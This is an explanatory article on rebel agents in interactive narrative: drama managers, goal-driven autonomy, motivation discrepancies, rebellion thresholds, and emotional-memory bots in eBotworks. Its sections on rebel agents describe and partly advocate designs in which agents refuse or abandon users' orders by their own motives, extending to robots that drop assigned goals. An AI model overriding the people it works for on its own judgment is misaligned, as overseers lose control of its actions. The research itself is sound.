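# Rebellious non-player characters and motivation discrepancies in interactive narrative

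## Characters that take orders and agents that choose their goals

In a game or interactive story, a rebellious non-player character is a program-controlled character that can refuse orders that conflict with its own motives. In the usual example, a player wants an item that belongs to someone else and orders a companion, whom the game presents as honest and law-abiding, to steal it. A conventional companion obeys, but a rebellious one may refuse and may then do something else, such as offering to pay.

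Here, an order is any goal, plan or action that a player or author assigns to a character. A motive is a value, trait, attachment or emotional memory that belongs to the character and lasts longer than whatever the character is currently doing.

The computer scientists Alexandra Coman and Héctor Muñoz-Avila coined the term "rebel agent" in 2014. *R-HTN* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026), a later paper on planning agents that can disobey their users, traces that work to digital games and the need for characters that respond more sensibly to a player's orders. The idea combined research on interactive stories, which gave a reason for wanting a character to refuse, with research on automated planning, which provided the techniques for building one that could.

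### Where the orders come from

Interactive narrative is a digital experience in which users create or change a dramatic storyline through their actions. Riedl and Bulitko's *Interactive Narrative*, a survey of about twenty years of research, lists several ways users can act. They can play a character (usually the protagonist), give orders to computer-controlled characters, or alter the fictional world directly. In one example, a user plays Hamlet and kills Claudius in the first act instead of hesitating for most of the play. Shakespeare's script doesn't cover what the other characters would do next, so the program running the play has to determine it.

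Non-player characters, or NPCs, take orders from both the player and the author. The author has a story to tell but can't be present while someone plays it. An author can write every branch in advance, as the Choose Your Own Adventure books did, but the amount of writing can grow exponentially with the number of choices. In 1992, the computer scientist Joseph Bates proposed an alternative called the drama manager, a program that monitors the whole fictional world as the story runs and steers it by standards the author has set. It does roughly the job of the game master in a tabletop role-playing game.

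In *An Oz-Centric Review of Interactive Drama and Believable Agents*, Mateas (1999) writes that a drama manager can change the physical world, induce characters to follow a course of action, and add or delete characters. The manager typically works through the NPCs, and ideally the player never notices the steering.

Riedl and Bulitko describe two ways to handle a player who tries to kill an NPC the plot needs later. The manager can prevent the killing, for instance by making the player's gun jam. Or it can let the character die and rebuild the story around the loss, perhaps by giving the part to another NPC. Reassigning the part amounts to giving an order, and the new NPC may have no reason of its own to do what the plot now requires.

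Systems differ in how much control the manager has over the characters. Under the approach that Riedl and Bulitko call strong story, NPCs do nothing without the manager's guidance and permission. Under strong autonomy, each NPC is an independent agent with no information about the needs of the plot. Most systems fall between the two. In *Façade*, an interactive drama released in 2005, the manager keeps the plot coherent and the characters decide how to perform each unit of it. In the Automated Story Director, a research system, characters act on their own until the manager gives an order, then find a smooth transition from what they were doing to what it requires.

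Both designs give a character some latitude over how it carries out an order, but neither, as Riedl and Bulitko describe them, lets the character refuse. Mitchell, in *Modeling the Internal Monologue*, still treats the design of narrative agents as a trade-off between authorial control and character agency, and looks for a middle way in which an authored story emerges from deeply simulated characters.

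### Why obedience can look wrong

The case for letting a character refuse orders rests on believability, a term that AI researchers borrowed from literature, theatre and animation. *The role of emotion in believable agents* (Bates, 1994) uses the term for a character that gives the illusion of life and so permits the audience to suspend disbelief. Unlike a believable person in the everyday sense, such a character need not seem honest or reliable. Bates drew on Disney's animators, two of whom had written of drawings that "appear to think and make decisions and act of their own volition".

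Bates worked in the Oz Project, a group at Carnegie Mellon University that studied believable characters and interactive drama together. Mateas, another member, distinguishes believable from realistic with the example of Bugs Bunny, who is believable but not realistic. A character succeeds if the audience finds it believable, whether it is clever or stupid, well or badly adapted to its surroundings. AI researchers, by contrast, usually measure a program by its competence, such as how many problems it solved or how long the robot ran before it got into trouble.

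The Oz group drew up a list of requirements for characters from the writings of animators and playwrights. Characters need personality, emotion and social relationships, they need to change over time, and they need some basic abilities that human actors already have, such as pursuing several goals at once. Self-motivation is the requirement most relevant to refusal. A character should have its own drives and pursue them whether or not anybody is interacting with it. A character that only carries out orders cannot meet this requirement, because somebody else initiates everything it does.

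A self-motivated character could pursue its own ends in quiet moments and still obey every order, so the argument for disobedience needs a second premise, consistency. Warpefelt, Johansson and Verhagen (2013), in *Analyzing the believability of game character behavior using the Game Agent Matrix*, take this premise from Bryan Loyall, also of the Oz group. It holds that a character must always act in keeping with its personality, feelings and situation, and that a lapse destroys the illusion. Obedience therefore becomes a problem whenever an order conflicts with what the audience already knows about the character. For example, if an honest companion steals on request, the player learns that its honesty was superficial.

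Many characters in commercial games tolerate too much from the player. Warpefelt and colleagues studied 20 games, recorded their play sessions and graded the NPCs' behaviour by whether it strengthened or weakened immersion. In *The Elder Scrolls IV: Oblivion*, an NPC let the player push him into a canal without protest, then greeted the player warmly when the player jumped in after him. In *Warhammer 40,000: Space Marine*, friendly NPCs carried on as before while the player shot at them. In *The Elder Scrolls III: Morrowind*, the player slept in a house owner's bed without the owner noticing. In many of the games, NPCs answered the same question repeatedly and never told the player to stop bothering them.

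This is suggestive but indirect evidence for the value of refusal. The researchers did the grading themselves, and the incidents involve characters who fail to protest at mistreatment, not characters who carry out orders that offend them. The study supports the claim that characters who tolerate anything look hollow, but only an audience can judge whether they would look better if they refused orders.

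Obedience can also be in character. A devoted servant or a frightened recruit may do whatever the player orders, and it would be out of character for either to refuse. The argument from believability therefore supports making characters' obedience depend on who they are, rather than making them refuse often.

### Alignment, a one-label model of motives

To build such a character, an author has to give the program some record of what the character is like. The simplest record is a label, such as an alignment in the tabletop role-playing game *Dungeons & Dragons*. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues cite alignments from a 1978 rulebook by Gary Gygax, the game's co-creator. An alignment describes a character's moral outlook in a word or two, such as "good", "evil" or "lawful good". If the player orders an NPC to act against its alignment, the NPC may refuse. The companion who will not steal is lawful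 good in these terms, and refuses because the order conflicts with that label.

A label like this takes an author almost no effort to write, and players can predict how it will make a character behave. But it is very coarse, because it gives every lawful good character the same reason to object to the same theft. It doesn't record the character's history (somebody once robbed this companion) or attachments (the shopkeeper is the companion's sister), or how much the character minds.

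Mateas had a related worry about characters built from general personality scales, which he compared to setting knobs. He asked how many knobs an author would need to tune in Bugs Bunny, Hamlet, the Terminator and Bambi, since he thought their differences far outweighed their similarities. Alignment gives an author only one or two knobs, which is enough to make a character refuse but probably not enough to make the refusal distinctive to that character.

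### States, goals and plans

In planning, a state is a description of the world at one moment, which a planner stores as a set of facts. In the notation of Muñoz-Avila and colleagues, for example, *at(5, (10, 11))* means that agent 5 is in grid cell (10, 11). An action turns one state into another and is available only in some states. For example, a character can't buy an amulet without money. A goal is a condition that the agent tries to make true. A plan is a sequence of actions *a*₁, *a*₂, …, *a*ₙ, and it achieves the goal if carrying them out in order from the current state leads to a state where the condition holds.

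Suppose a state contains three facts: the companion is in the shop, the shopkeeper has the amulet, and the companion has fifty coins. The player's order sets the goal that the companion has the amulet. The companion could buy it, or wait until the shopkeeper looks away and steal it. Both plans achieve the goal, so a planner that checks nothing else can choose between them only by cost, and stealing saves fifty coins.

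The same order can be harmless or objectionable depending on how the character carries it out, so a character that judges orders by its own motives has to consider plans as well as goals.

### Goal-driven autonomy

A classical planning agent follows what Mateas calls the sense-plan-act cycle. It updates its description of the state from what it senses, makes a plan for its current goal, carries out the plan, and begins again with the same goal. Muñoz-Avila, Jaidee and colleagues (2010), in *Goal-Driven Autonomy with Case-Based Reasoning*, observed that the vast majority of planning research assumed a goal that never changes. When something goes wrong, such an agent looks for another way to reach the same goal.

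Goal-driven autonomy (GDA) is a design that lets an agent change its goal. *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation*, by Molineaux, Klenk and Aha, presents an early example, ARTUE (Autonomous Response to Unexpected Events), which was built to reason about which goals to pursue when something unexpected happened in a complex simulation. Dannenhauer's *Self Monitoring Goal Driven Autonomy Agents* adapts a small case from their work. A naval convoy is delivering equipment. Its plan comes with expectations, which are facts that should hold along the way if all goes well. Suppose one of them is that the route is clear. An escort vessel then detects a contact it cannot identify.

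The agent that controls the convoy now goes through four steps.

1. **Discrepancy detection.** The agent compares the state it observes with the state it expected. The route should have been clear and it is not. This mismatch is the discrepancy.
2. **Explanation.** The agent generates one or more hypotheses about the cause. The contact might be a fishing boat off its usual course, or a hostile ship lying in wait.
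3. **Goal formulation.** Using the explanation, the agent may form goals that it did not have before. Dannenhauer gives two candidates: abort the mission and return to the port of departure, or hold the convoy and send escorts to identify the contact.
4. **Goal management.** The agent selects which goals to pursue. If it chooses to identify the contact, the planner constructs a plan for that, with fresh expectations attached, and the cycle starts again.

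An agent that could only replan would have looked for a way around the contact and continued the delivery. GDA is based on the idea that after a surprise, the old goal may be the wrong one to pursue, even if the agent finds a good new route.

An agent can detect a discrepancy only when the world violates one of its expectations, which can concern a single object or a larger pattern. For the strategy game *StarCraft*, Dannenhauer and Muñoz-Avila gave an agent expectations such as control of two particular regions of the map. They counted a region as controlled by a player if that player had at least one unit there and no other player did, so a single enemy scout entering the region produced a discrepancy. In later work, they had an agent combine the effects of the actions it had carried out so far and check them against the world. This method ignores facts irrelevant to the goal and keeps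 those that the rest of the plan still needs.

The convoy's surprise comes from the outside world. Coman and Muñoz-Avila adapted the design so that a character could also react to a motivation discrepancy, a conflict between its motives and either its order, its plan or the situation it observes. This conflict can lead to a new goal, as the unknown contact did.

### Reasoning from cases

Their version of GDA was to be case-based. Case-based reasoning solves a new problem by recalling a similar past one and reusing what was learned from it. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, give the example of a physician who examines a patient, remembers another patient from two weeks earlier with the same important symptoms, and starts from that patient's diagnosis and treatment. An irrelevant resemblance, such as hair colour, would not help. Aamodt and Plaza describe a cycle of four processes: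 the program *retrieves* the most similar stored case, *reuses* its solution on the new problem, *revises* that solution if a test shows it to be faulty, and *retains* whatever is likely to help later. Failures are also worth storing. In another of their examples, a drilling engineer remembers a mistake made during an earlier blowout and avoids repeating it. A past case can also be a reason to refuse, as when a financial consultant recalls a company in similar trouble and recommends turning down a loan. The method is attractive for story characters because the author can supply a stock of remembered episodes instead of writing a general theory of what a character will and won't do. The character's response to a new situation then depends on which episode the situation most resembles.

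### Rebel agents and compliant agents

By 2015, researchers had combined these ideas to define a rebel agent as one that has motives, reasons about its own goals, and can refuse a goal, a plan or part of a plan that conflicts with its motives. The order may come from a human user, such as the player, or from another agent, such as the drama manager. If the conflict is intense enough, the agent may form a new goal that protects its motives.

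A rebel agent is defined by its ability to refuse orders, but it still carries out those that raise little or no conflict. The definition also doesn't require a story. Coman and Muñoz-Avila gave their agents motives to make them believable, but a rebel agent could also work with a person and refuse an order because it has information the person lacks.

The opposite of a rebel agent is a compliant agent, which attempts whatever tasks the user assigns, considering nothing else. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues credit this term to the 2014 paper too. A compliant agent can plan well, and it can fail at an impossible task, which may look a little like refusal from the outside. Goal-driven autonomy does not make an agent a rebel either. A convoy that heads back to port has dropped its assigned goal of delivering equipment because of what it met at sea, not because the goal conflicted with a motive of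 its own.

If the player orders a compliant companion to steal the amulet from the shop, it only needs to work out whether the shopkeeper is looking. A rebel companion given the same order must first check the theft against its motives, and it may leave the amulet on the counter even when nobody is watching.

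## Detecting a conflict between an order and a character's motives

A companion ordered to steal needs a way to notice when the order conflicts with its motives and a way to decide what to do instead. Coman and Muñoz-Avila adapted both from goal-driven autonomy (GDA), which Muñoz-Avila and other colleagues had already used in programs that play games. Those programs changed goals when they were losing, although they had no motives, and much of the later design follows from how they changed goals.

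### Changing goals to win a game

*Applying Goal Driven Autonomy to a Team Shooter Game* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and colleagues, 2010) brought the design to a shooter game. In the same year, members of the group tested a case-based version in a multi-agent game, where it outperformed a rival that chose new goals with rules instead of cases and another that could only replan. The second comparison gives some support to the idea that an agent sometimes needs a new goal after a surprise.

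Designers of such agents had to specify what counted as a discrepancy and how to resolve it. Jaidee, Muñoz-Avila and Aha, in *Integrated Learning for Goal-Driven Autonomy*, introduced an algorithm that learns this knowledge and stores it as cases.

Jaidee, Muñoz-Avila and Aha (2013), in *Case-Based Goal-Driven Coordination of Multiple Learning Agents*, then built a player called GDA-C for Wargus, a real-time strategy game in which each side gathers gold and wood, constructs buildings, trains an army and tries to destroy the other side. Earlier goal-driven players had controlled only part of such a game. One used GDA only to decide which units to produce, and another played scenarios with a fixed number of units and no buildings. GDA-C controls most aspects of play. It has twelve learning programs, one for each type of unit or building, so one program runs all the archers and another runs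 all the barracks.

Splitting the work this way saves memory. If each of *n* types has *t* states and *m* actions, a single learner needs a table with *nt* × *nm* entries, while *n* separate learners need *n* × *tm* in total. With twelve types of equal size, that is a twelfth of the space. The learners cooperate because they share one reward, which depends on hit points (the damage a unit or building can still take). The score for a state is the total hit points of the agent's own side minus the enemy's.

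GDA-C keeps two stores of cases. The first pairs goals with policies. A policy specifies which actions each type of unit should prefer in each state, and its goal is the last state the agent reached while following it. The second store helps the agent change goals. Each entry pairs the agent's current goal with a discrepancy and lists other goals to try next, each with the estimated return from pursuing it.

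The following example, with invented numbers, shows how a mismatch leads to a new goal. Since the last check, the agent's side has lost 100 hit points and the enemy has lost 50, so the reward is −50. Because the reward is negative, the agent looks for what went wrong. It expects none of the features it tracks to decrease. If its army had 8 footmen, 4 archers and 2 knights at the last check and now has 5, 4 and 3, only the number of footmen has fallen. The agent records this discrepancy as a row of truth values, *d* = (true, false, false).

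The agent then finds the entry for *d* under its current goal. It usually picks the goal with the highest estimate, but with a small probability *ε* it picks one at random, which lets it discover when a neglected goal is better. The first store supplies a policy for the new goal. The agent also uses the reward to update its estimate for the goal it was pursuing, so a goal that keeps leading to losses becomes less attractive.

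A discrepancy alone does not make the agent change its goal. An agent that loses three footmen while destroying half of the enemy's army has a positive reward, so it keeps its goal. In effect, GDA-C first checks whether things are going badly and only then works out how. The rebellion threshold in the later designs similarly stops the agent from reacting to every mismatch.

Jaidee and colleagues tested whether changing goals helped by comparing GDA-C with ClassQL, the same system without the goal-changing part. ClassQL keeps improving one policy throughout a game. The maps were 32×32, 64×64 and 128×128 cells. Each side began with one worker, one main building and a nearby gold mine, and a forest between them gave both sides time to build an army. Both systems trained against five opponents, including the two best entries in a student tournament. The researchers swapped sides and races to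 keep the games fair, counted wins and averaged ten runs.

Both systems did well against the computer opponent that comes with Wargus, which can challenge an average human player, and GDA-C did better than ClassQL on all three maps. When the two systems played each other, the result depended on the map. On the small map, ClassQL led at first, and GDA-C began to beat it only after about 110 rounds of training. On the medium map, the two started level and GDA-C soon pulled ahead, though it still lost some rounds. On the large map, ClassQL won, and further training did not change the trend.

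Jaidee and colleagues believe that ClassQL had learned a very good, perhaps optimal, strategy for the large map, while GDA-C kept retrieving policies that could not beat it. They suggest that the agent should eventually stop changing goals, but do not say how it would recognise when to stop. A story character could have the same problem. A companion that reconsiders its errand at every setback might seem fickle and might never finish anything.

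GDA-C implements only two of the four GDA steps. It detects discrepancies and forms new goals, but it does not explain the discrepancies, and it replaces one goal with another instead of managing several. It also has no basis for objecting to an order. All its goals serve the same score, which is based on hit points, so it would send its footmen to certain death if that raised the score.

### From expectations to motives

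Coman and Muñoz-Avila proposed a different reason to change goals in *Motivation Discrepancies for Rebel Agents*, a paper for a 2014 workshop in Cork on case-based agents. They described the work in its subtitle as only steps "towards a framework", and a year later they were still developing both the framework and a first prototype.

Amos-Binks, Dannenhauer and Aha, in *Computational Models of Rebel Agent Behavior for Interactive Narrative*, list three types of motivation discrepancy in the 2014 design. The agent's motives can conflict with:

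- (A) its current plan
- (B) the state it observes
- (C) its current goal

The earlier GDA agents test whether the observed state *s* differs from the expected state *X*. The new agent tests whether its motives *M* conflict with its plan *π*, the observed state *s* or its goal *g*.

Conflict is harder to compute than difference. A program can tell whether two states differ by checking whether either contains a fact that the other lacks. For a motive such as honesty, an author has to specify, directly or through examples, which plans, states and goals violate it, because honesty is not a list of facts about the world.

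The new test can also give a different result from the old one. Suppose the companion arrives at the shop to buy the amulet and finds the door locked. Its plan assumed that the shop would be open, so an expectation has failed, but nothing conflicts with its motives. Now suppose the companion steals the amulet while the shopkeeper is in the back room, as planned. Every expectation holds, so an agent that monitors only its expectations would count the theft as a success, even though the companion has acted against its honesty.

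By 2015, Coman and Muñoz-Avila had slightly narrowed their definition of a motivation discrepancy to a conflict with the assigned goal or course of action, leaving out the observed state. But in one of their scenarios from that year, a character rebels because of what it sees on the way to a destination, so the broader definition fits their idea better.

Amos-Binks and colleagues point out that an agent's motives can change, so it may come to object to a plan it once accepted. For example, a companion who has robbed shops for years might befriend a shopkeeper halfway through the story. This is a reason to check for conflicts both when the order arrives and while the plan is under way.

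Frequent checks take work, however. Amos-Binks and colleagues explain that, in research on agents that commit to intentions, observing the world is relatively easy but reconsidering a commitment is computationally demanding. An agent therefore can't reconsider after every observation, and the theory does not fully specify when it should. Amos-Binks and colleagues treat a motivation discrepancy as one more signal to reconsider. This only helps if noticing a conflict takes much less work than rethinking the goal, which is plausible for a simple label like "lawful good" and less so for a character with a long history.

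It's also unclear which program should run the check. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues write that the 2014 work used the idea of a drama manager that assesses whether the player's order conflicts with the character's motives, and that it laid the basis for agents that compare the results of planning with their own motives. A player might not notice the difference, but it matters to the story's author. A drama manager that has access to the plot could ignore a conflict when a refusal would ruin the story, while a character that runs its own check without that access would refuse anyway.

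### Three conflicts over one amulet

In the earlier example, the player orders a lawful-good companion who has fifty coins to fetch an amulet from a shop. Small changes to the story produce all three types of conflict.

In the first version, the planner proposes theft because it is free. This is a type A conflict because the agent's motives conflict with one step of the plan, not with the goal or the shop. To detect it, the agent has to compare each step of the plan with its motives before acting.

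The four GDA steps might then go as follows. The agent detects that taking the amulet without paying conflicts with its honesty. It explains the conflict by the fact that the planner looked only at cost. It forms a new goal, that the shopkeeper has received a fair price for the amulet. Finally, it decides whether this goal replaces the player's order or stands beside it. If both goals stand, buying the amulet satisfies them together and the player gets the amulet after all. (In their 2026 system, Muñoz-Avila and colleagues keep the original goal and repair the plan instead.)

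In the second version, the planner proposes a purchase from the start. On the way to the shop, the companion sees a pickpocket take a pilgrim's purse. The order and the plan are both honest, and neither involves the pilgrim. An agent that monitors only the conditions its plan depends on would walk past. A rebel agent also compares what it observes with its motives, so it can detect a type B conflict and form the goal of getting the purse back to the pilgrim.

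The companion in this version has no objection to the order it put aside. Type B therefore covers interruptions as well as ordinary refusals, and a player might see the companion as distracted rather than defiant. Amos-Binks and colleagues give a hypothetical example from robotics in which the order itself becomes temporarily unacceptable. A robot helping a person carry a heavy object sees an obstacle behind the person and refuses to continue until the path is safe.

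In the third version, set later in the story, the player has quarrelled with the shopkeeper and orders the companion to have her imprisoned for a theft she did not commit. The companion could plant evidence, bribe a witness or forge a letter, but an honest character would object to the outcome whatever the method. This is a type C conflict, which the agent can detect before making any plan. It might form the opposite goal, that the shopkeeper stays free, and go to warn her.

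Types A and C can be hard to tell apart. Suppose the shopkeeper refuses to sell the amulet at any price, so every remaining plan involves theft. The goal still looks innocent by itself, but the companion can't achieve it honestly. An agent that examines one plan at a time would reject each theft and request another plan until none were left. To refuse sooner, it would need to recognise that all the plans share the same fault.

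The boundary between types B and C can also be unclear. Amos-Binks and colleagues also imagine a hotel robot that refuses to retrieve luggage for someone who is trying to steal from the guests. Retrieving luggage is normally a good goal for a hotel robot, and it is objectionable here only because of what this person intends, so one could describe the conflict as either a bad goal or a bad situation. The label matters less than whether the agent considers the goal and the situation together, because an agent that checked only the goal would give the thief the luggage.

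### Intensity and the rebellion threshold

Like any rebel agent, the companion refuses an order when the intensity it perceives in the conflict exceeds a limit called the rebellion threshold.

The table below applies three possible thresholds to the amulet story. The intensities, on a scale from 0 to 10, are made up for illustration.

| What the companion faces | Type | Intensity | Threshold 4 | Threshold 6 | Threshold 8 |
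| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A plan to get a lower price by telling a white lie | A | 2 | carries on | carries on | carries on |
| The sight of a pickpocket robbing a pilgrim | B | 5 | breaks off | carries on | carries on |
| A plan to steal the amulet | A | 7 | refuses | refuses | carries on |
| An order to have an innocent shopkeeper imprisoned | C | 9 | refuses | refuses | refuses |

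With a threshold of 6, the companion behaves much as the player would expect an honest person to. It tells a white lie and ignores a pickpocket while on an errand, but it will not steal. With a threshold of 8, it steals the amulet and refuses only to have an innocent woman locked up, so the player would probably see it as a thief with some scruples. With a threshold of 4, it interrupts the errand to chase a pickpocket, which the player may find charming at first but tiresome when it keeps happening.

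All three companions have the same motives at the same intensities, and a single number is enough to change what sort of character the player meets.

### What the proposal leaves open

Amos-Binks et al. and Muñoz-Avila et al. both describe the 2014 design, but neither gives a formula for intensity, a ranking of motives or a rule for choosing the new goal. The omissions matter because these details can determine whether the character obeys.

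Take intensity first, and suppose that the shopkeeper is the companion's sister. Stealing the amulet now conflicts with honesty at 7 and with family loyalty at, say, 4. Write *i*(*m*, *π*) for the intensity of the conflict between a motive *m* and a plan *π*. The agent could combine the two values in several ways:

- the sum, 7 + 4 = 11
- the maximum, max(7, 4) = 7
- the average, (7 + 4) / 2 = 5.5

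With a threshold of 6, the companion refuses under the first two rules and robs its sister under the third. Averaging is clearly a mistake here, because a second reason to object has made the objection weaker. Adding is better, but a series of trivial annoyances could eventually push a character over the threshold. That may not be a fault, since people sometimes behave that way. Taking the maximum avoids both problems, but it makes robbing a sister no worse than robbing a stranger.

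A threshold can't settle a conflict between two motives either. Suppose the player is dying from a curse that only the amulet can lift, and the companion is loyal as well as honest but has no money. Stealing the amulet conflicts with honesty at 7, and letting the player die conflicts with loyalty at 9. A good writer could make either choice believable, but both conflicts are above the threshold, so the agent needs another rule to choose between them. The companion steals the amulet if the rule is to choose the option with the weaker conflict, but lets the player die if the author has ranked honesty above loyalty.

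A character that refuses an order also needs a new goal, and requiring that goal to protect its motive does little to narrow the choice. A companion that refuses to steal the amulet could offer to pay for it, warn the shopkeeper or leave the player for good. All three protect its honesty, but they lead to very different stories.

Earlier GDA research offers some candidates for a rule. Jaidee and colleagues mention systems that select goals with hand-written rules, rank them in a priority list, or elicit them from a user. An author could write rules or a list for a story character without much difficulty. Asking the user is more awkward if the user is the player who gave the objectionable order, although a companion that refuses to steal and then asks what else it can do might seem natural. GDA-C's own method, learning from results, is the hardest to transfer because its designers could measure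 success in hit points, and nobody has an equivalent score for how well a refusal went.

The explanation step is also difficult because some acts only look like violations. If the shopkeeper originally stole the amulet from the player, taking it back may not be theft. The conflict then disappears, even though the plan and the companion's honesty are unchanged. Jaidee and colleagues left explanation out of GDA-C but noted that other researchers had shown its value for selecting goals. It seems at least as valuable for a character with scruples, which would otherwise refuse some orders without good reason.

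### Orders that undo earlier successes

A later variant avoids measuring motives by looking for conflicts between an order and the goals the agent has already achieved. Mohammad, Cox and Molineaux (2020), in *Rebel Agents That Adapt to Goal Expectation Failures*, built it in MIDCA, a software architecture in which one cycle perceives, plans and acts while a second monitors the first. An earlier MIDCA agent, by Boggs, Dannenhauer and colleagues (2018), classified a goal as undesirable if pursuing it would lead to a state of lower utility. It then rebelled with a certain probability and asked a human for permission. Mohammad and colleagues wanted a basis for rebellion other than utility and chance. Their agent expects an achieved goal to stay achieved unless something undoes it. After this expectation fails, the agent checks its remaining goals, and if one of them would cause another such failure,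 it informs the human and drops that goal.

Their example is a gardening robot whose five goals are to remove two invasive plants and preserve three native ones. Its herbicide also kills plants on neighbouring squares. The robot sprays the first invasive plant and kills one native plant. It then works out that spraying the second invasive plant would kill the other two native plants, and refuses. It achieves three of its five goals, because one invasive plant is gone and two native plants are alive. Spraying both invasive plants would achieve only two.

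Mohammad and colleagues also ran 2,000 random scenarios on a 6×6 grid, with between 1 and 20 goals in each, and the rebel agent achieved a larger share of its goals than an agent that never refused. This is unsurprising given the scoring. A spray that removes one invasive plant and one native plant leaves the score unchanged, and a spray that removes one invasive plant and two native plants lowers it, so refusing can only backfire when a single spray would remove several invasive plants. The agent also had to lose something before it started checking, even though it already had a model of its world in these tests. The researchers intend a future version to learn from such failures, but they did not test learning.

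This conflict is comparatively easy to detect because the order and the achieved goals are both conditions on the state of the garden. The agent can predict the spray's effects and check which conditions would no longer hold, so nobody has to define or quantify honesty. But the robot has no motive of its own to protect native plants. It refuses one order because of its other orders, and it would have had no reason to object if its operator had told it to clear the whole garden.

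## Emotional memory as a source of refusal

A character's own motives can come from its past. In 2015, Coman and Muñoz-Avila, working with Kellen Gillespie of Knexus Research, proposed that a rebel agent should store memories of scenes together with emotions. When the agent meets a similar scene, the old emotion returns, and if it is strong enough, the agent abandons its order.

They planned to build this agent in eBotworks, a simulator whose users direct software robots, or bots, through a chat window. A user types "Go here" and clicks on the map, and the bot drives there. Until then, the bots had only found paths and avoided obstacles, and nobody had tried to make them believable. The researchers first described how the bots' perception would have to change at a May 2015 workshop in Atlanta, whose proceedings are titled *Goal Reasoning* (Aha, Anderson and colleagues, 2015). A second paper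 that year added the case-based memory and a way to fill it. The second paper reports no experiment, so the argument for its design depends on its logic and the psychology behind it.

### Remembering by place

People often remember an event when they return to where it happened. Psychologists call the matching of a cue to a stored memory *ecphory*, or location ecphory when the cue is a place. Gomes, Martinho and Paiva (2011), in *I've Been Here Before! Location and Appraisal in Memory Retrieval*, built an earlier version of this for game characters. Their example is a woman who walks past the garden where she had her first kiss. The smell of the flowers, the view and the crunch of the ground remind her of the kiss, but she finds all of them in the garden, so a program can use the garden's location as a substitute.

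This makes the test very simple. An agent at position *a* recalls an event that happened at position *e* if

distance(*a*, *e*) < *r*

where the author chooses *r*, for instance 2 metres. For 20 seconds after forming or recalling a memory, the agent can't recall it again, which stops it from reliving the same event at every step.

The agent then re-evaluates the remembered event. In the researchers' game, a player leads small creatures, the meemos, to an exit, and one meemo sees a friend fall into a deadly trap. The program scores the event between −10 and 10 from both points of view. If the scores are −6 for the meemo and −10 for its friend, the strength of the meemo's pity is the average of the two magnitudes, (6 + 10) / 2 = 8. When the meemo passes the trap again, the program multiplies this strength by a factor below 1, because recalling an event is usually less intense than living through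 it. With a factor of 0.5, the remembered pity is 4.

Each meemo also has a threshold for each emotion, which the program subtracts from that strength. Ignoring the influence of mood, a meemo with a pity threshold of 5 would pity its friend at the time but not on returning, while one with a threshold of 2 would feel pity both times. The meemos also choose paths that avoid places where bad things happened. Memory therefore already affects how they follow the player, although they don't refuse to go to the exit.

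Gomes and colleagues showed videos of the story to 96 people. When the surviving meemo passed the trap again, it looked sad in one version, didn't react in another, and looked happy in a third, as a character with random expressions might. The sad meemo scored higher than the unresponsive one for coherence, awareness, understandability and change with experience. Of these four scores, only coherence was significantly higher than the happy meemo's. Some viewers called the happy meemo "mean" or "sadistic". This is decent evidence that a character should react to its past, but it comes from one short scene, and the viewers never saw a memory make a character disobey.

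Coordinates work less well when a place changes. If the garden became a parking lot, the woman might walk past without thinking of the kiss, but an agent that relied on coordinates would still remember it. Gomes and colleagues acknowledged this limitation and accepted it because most agents can tell where they are, while few have simulated smell or hearing.

Coman, Gillespie and Muñoz-Avila wanted to match the contents of a scene instead, starting with what the agent sees. A memory could then return in a new place, such as a similar garden in another town. But two scenes can also resemble each other by accident.

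### What the agent stores and compares

Each case in the 2015 design pairs a past scene with an emotion. The scene can be as large as a street or as small as one object on a table. The emotion can be a single word, such as "joy", or a mixture of emotions at different intensities.

In the 2015 design, recalling a scene brings back the emotion stored with it, whatever the agent has come to care about since. A meemo instead judges a remembered event by its current rules, so its feelings about the past can change. If it had come to hate its dead friend, the same formulas could make it gloat at the trap.

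The researchers treat a scene as a hierarchy, an idea they took from the psychologist David Navon. A driving course might contain rows of traffic cones, a row contains single cones, and each cone has a colour. The higher levels are global and the lower ones local. By default, the agent perceives the global levels first and the details later, if at all. A bot that drives past quickly might notice a driving course but never the colour of its cones. This would be a big change for eBotworks, where agents by default perceive everything objectively. A bad mood can reverse the order, so that the agent starts with the details and may hardly notice the larger structure.

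To retrieve a memory, the agent has to measure how similar two scenes are. In case-based reasoning, a local similarity measure compares a single attribute, such as colour, and a global measure combines these comparisons into a score for the whole case. The researchers hoped to adapt measures that Bergmann and Stahl published in 1998, using the global measure for global perception and the local measure for local perception.

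They admitted that this would be hard. A box can be the whole of one remembered scene and a small detail of another. Bergmann and Stahl's method can compare objects at different levels of a hierarchy, but two scenes may have entirely different hierarchies. The researchers suggested treating each scene as a collection of objects and ignoring their positions. That would make comparison much easier, but it would undermine the global half of the design, because a driving course marked out with cones would look the same as a pile of cones.

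### The box and the traffic cones

The researchers illustrated the design with three scenarios on the same map. In each, a user orders the bot to drive to a location, and on the way it passes a box and then a driving course lined with traffic cones. The scenarios differ only in what the bot associates with the box.

In the first scenario, the box means nothing to the bot, so its mood stays neutral. It sees the driving course as a whole, and because it likes such courses, its mood improves slightly. It carries on to its destination.

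In the second, the bot has happy associations with the box. Its mood improves, and good moods favour global perception, which is already the default. It enjoys the driving course and carries on.

In the third, the box makes the bot sad, and its attention shifts to details. It largely ignores the driving course and focuses on the colour of the cones, which is similar to the box's. The colour reminds it of something sad in its past, such as a collision. Its mood gets worse and crosses the rebellion threshold, so the bot rebels.

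Some invented numbers can illustrate the third scenario. Suppose the cones are orange and the bot has two relevant memories. One is of a pleasant drive between yellow cones, with an emotion of +2, and the other is of a collision with an orange box, with an emotion of −7. Let *G* be the similarity in overall layout and *L* the similarity in colour, both between 0 and 1. If *w* is the share of attention that the bot gives to the whole scene, the total similarity is

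*S* = *wG* + (1 − *w*)*L*

| Memory | Emotion | *G* | *L* | *S* in a neutral mood (*w* = 0.8) | *S* in a bad mood (*w* = 0.2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pleasant drive | +2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| Collision | −7 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.78 |

In a neutral mood, the bot retrieves its memory of the pleasant drive, which raises its mood by 0.82 × 2, or about 1.6. In the third scenario, suppose the box has already lowered the bot's mood to −3. The bot retrieves its memory of the collision, which lowers its mood by another 0.78 × 7, or about 5.5, to −8.5. If its threshold for rebelling is −8, it abandons the order.

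The sad box lowers the bot's mood directly and also changes which memory the cones bring back. Neither effect is enough alone. If the bot were at −3 but still paid attention to the whole scene, the pleasant drive would lift its mood to about −1.4. If it focused on details but started from a neutral mood, the collision would take it only to −5.5.

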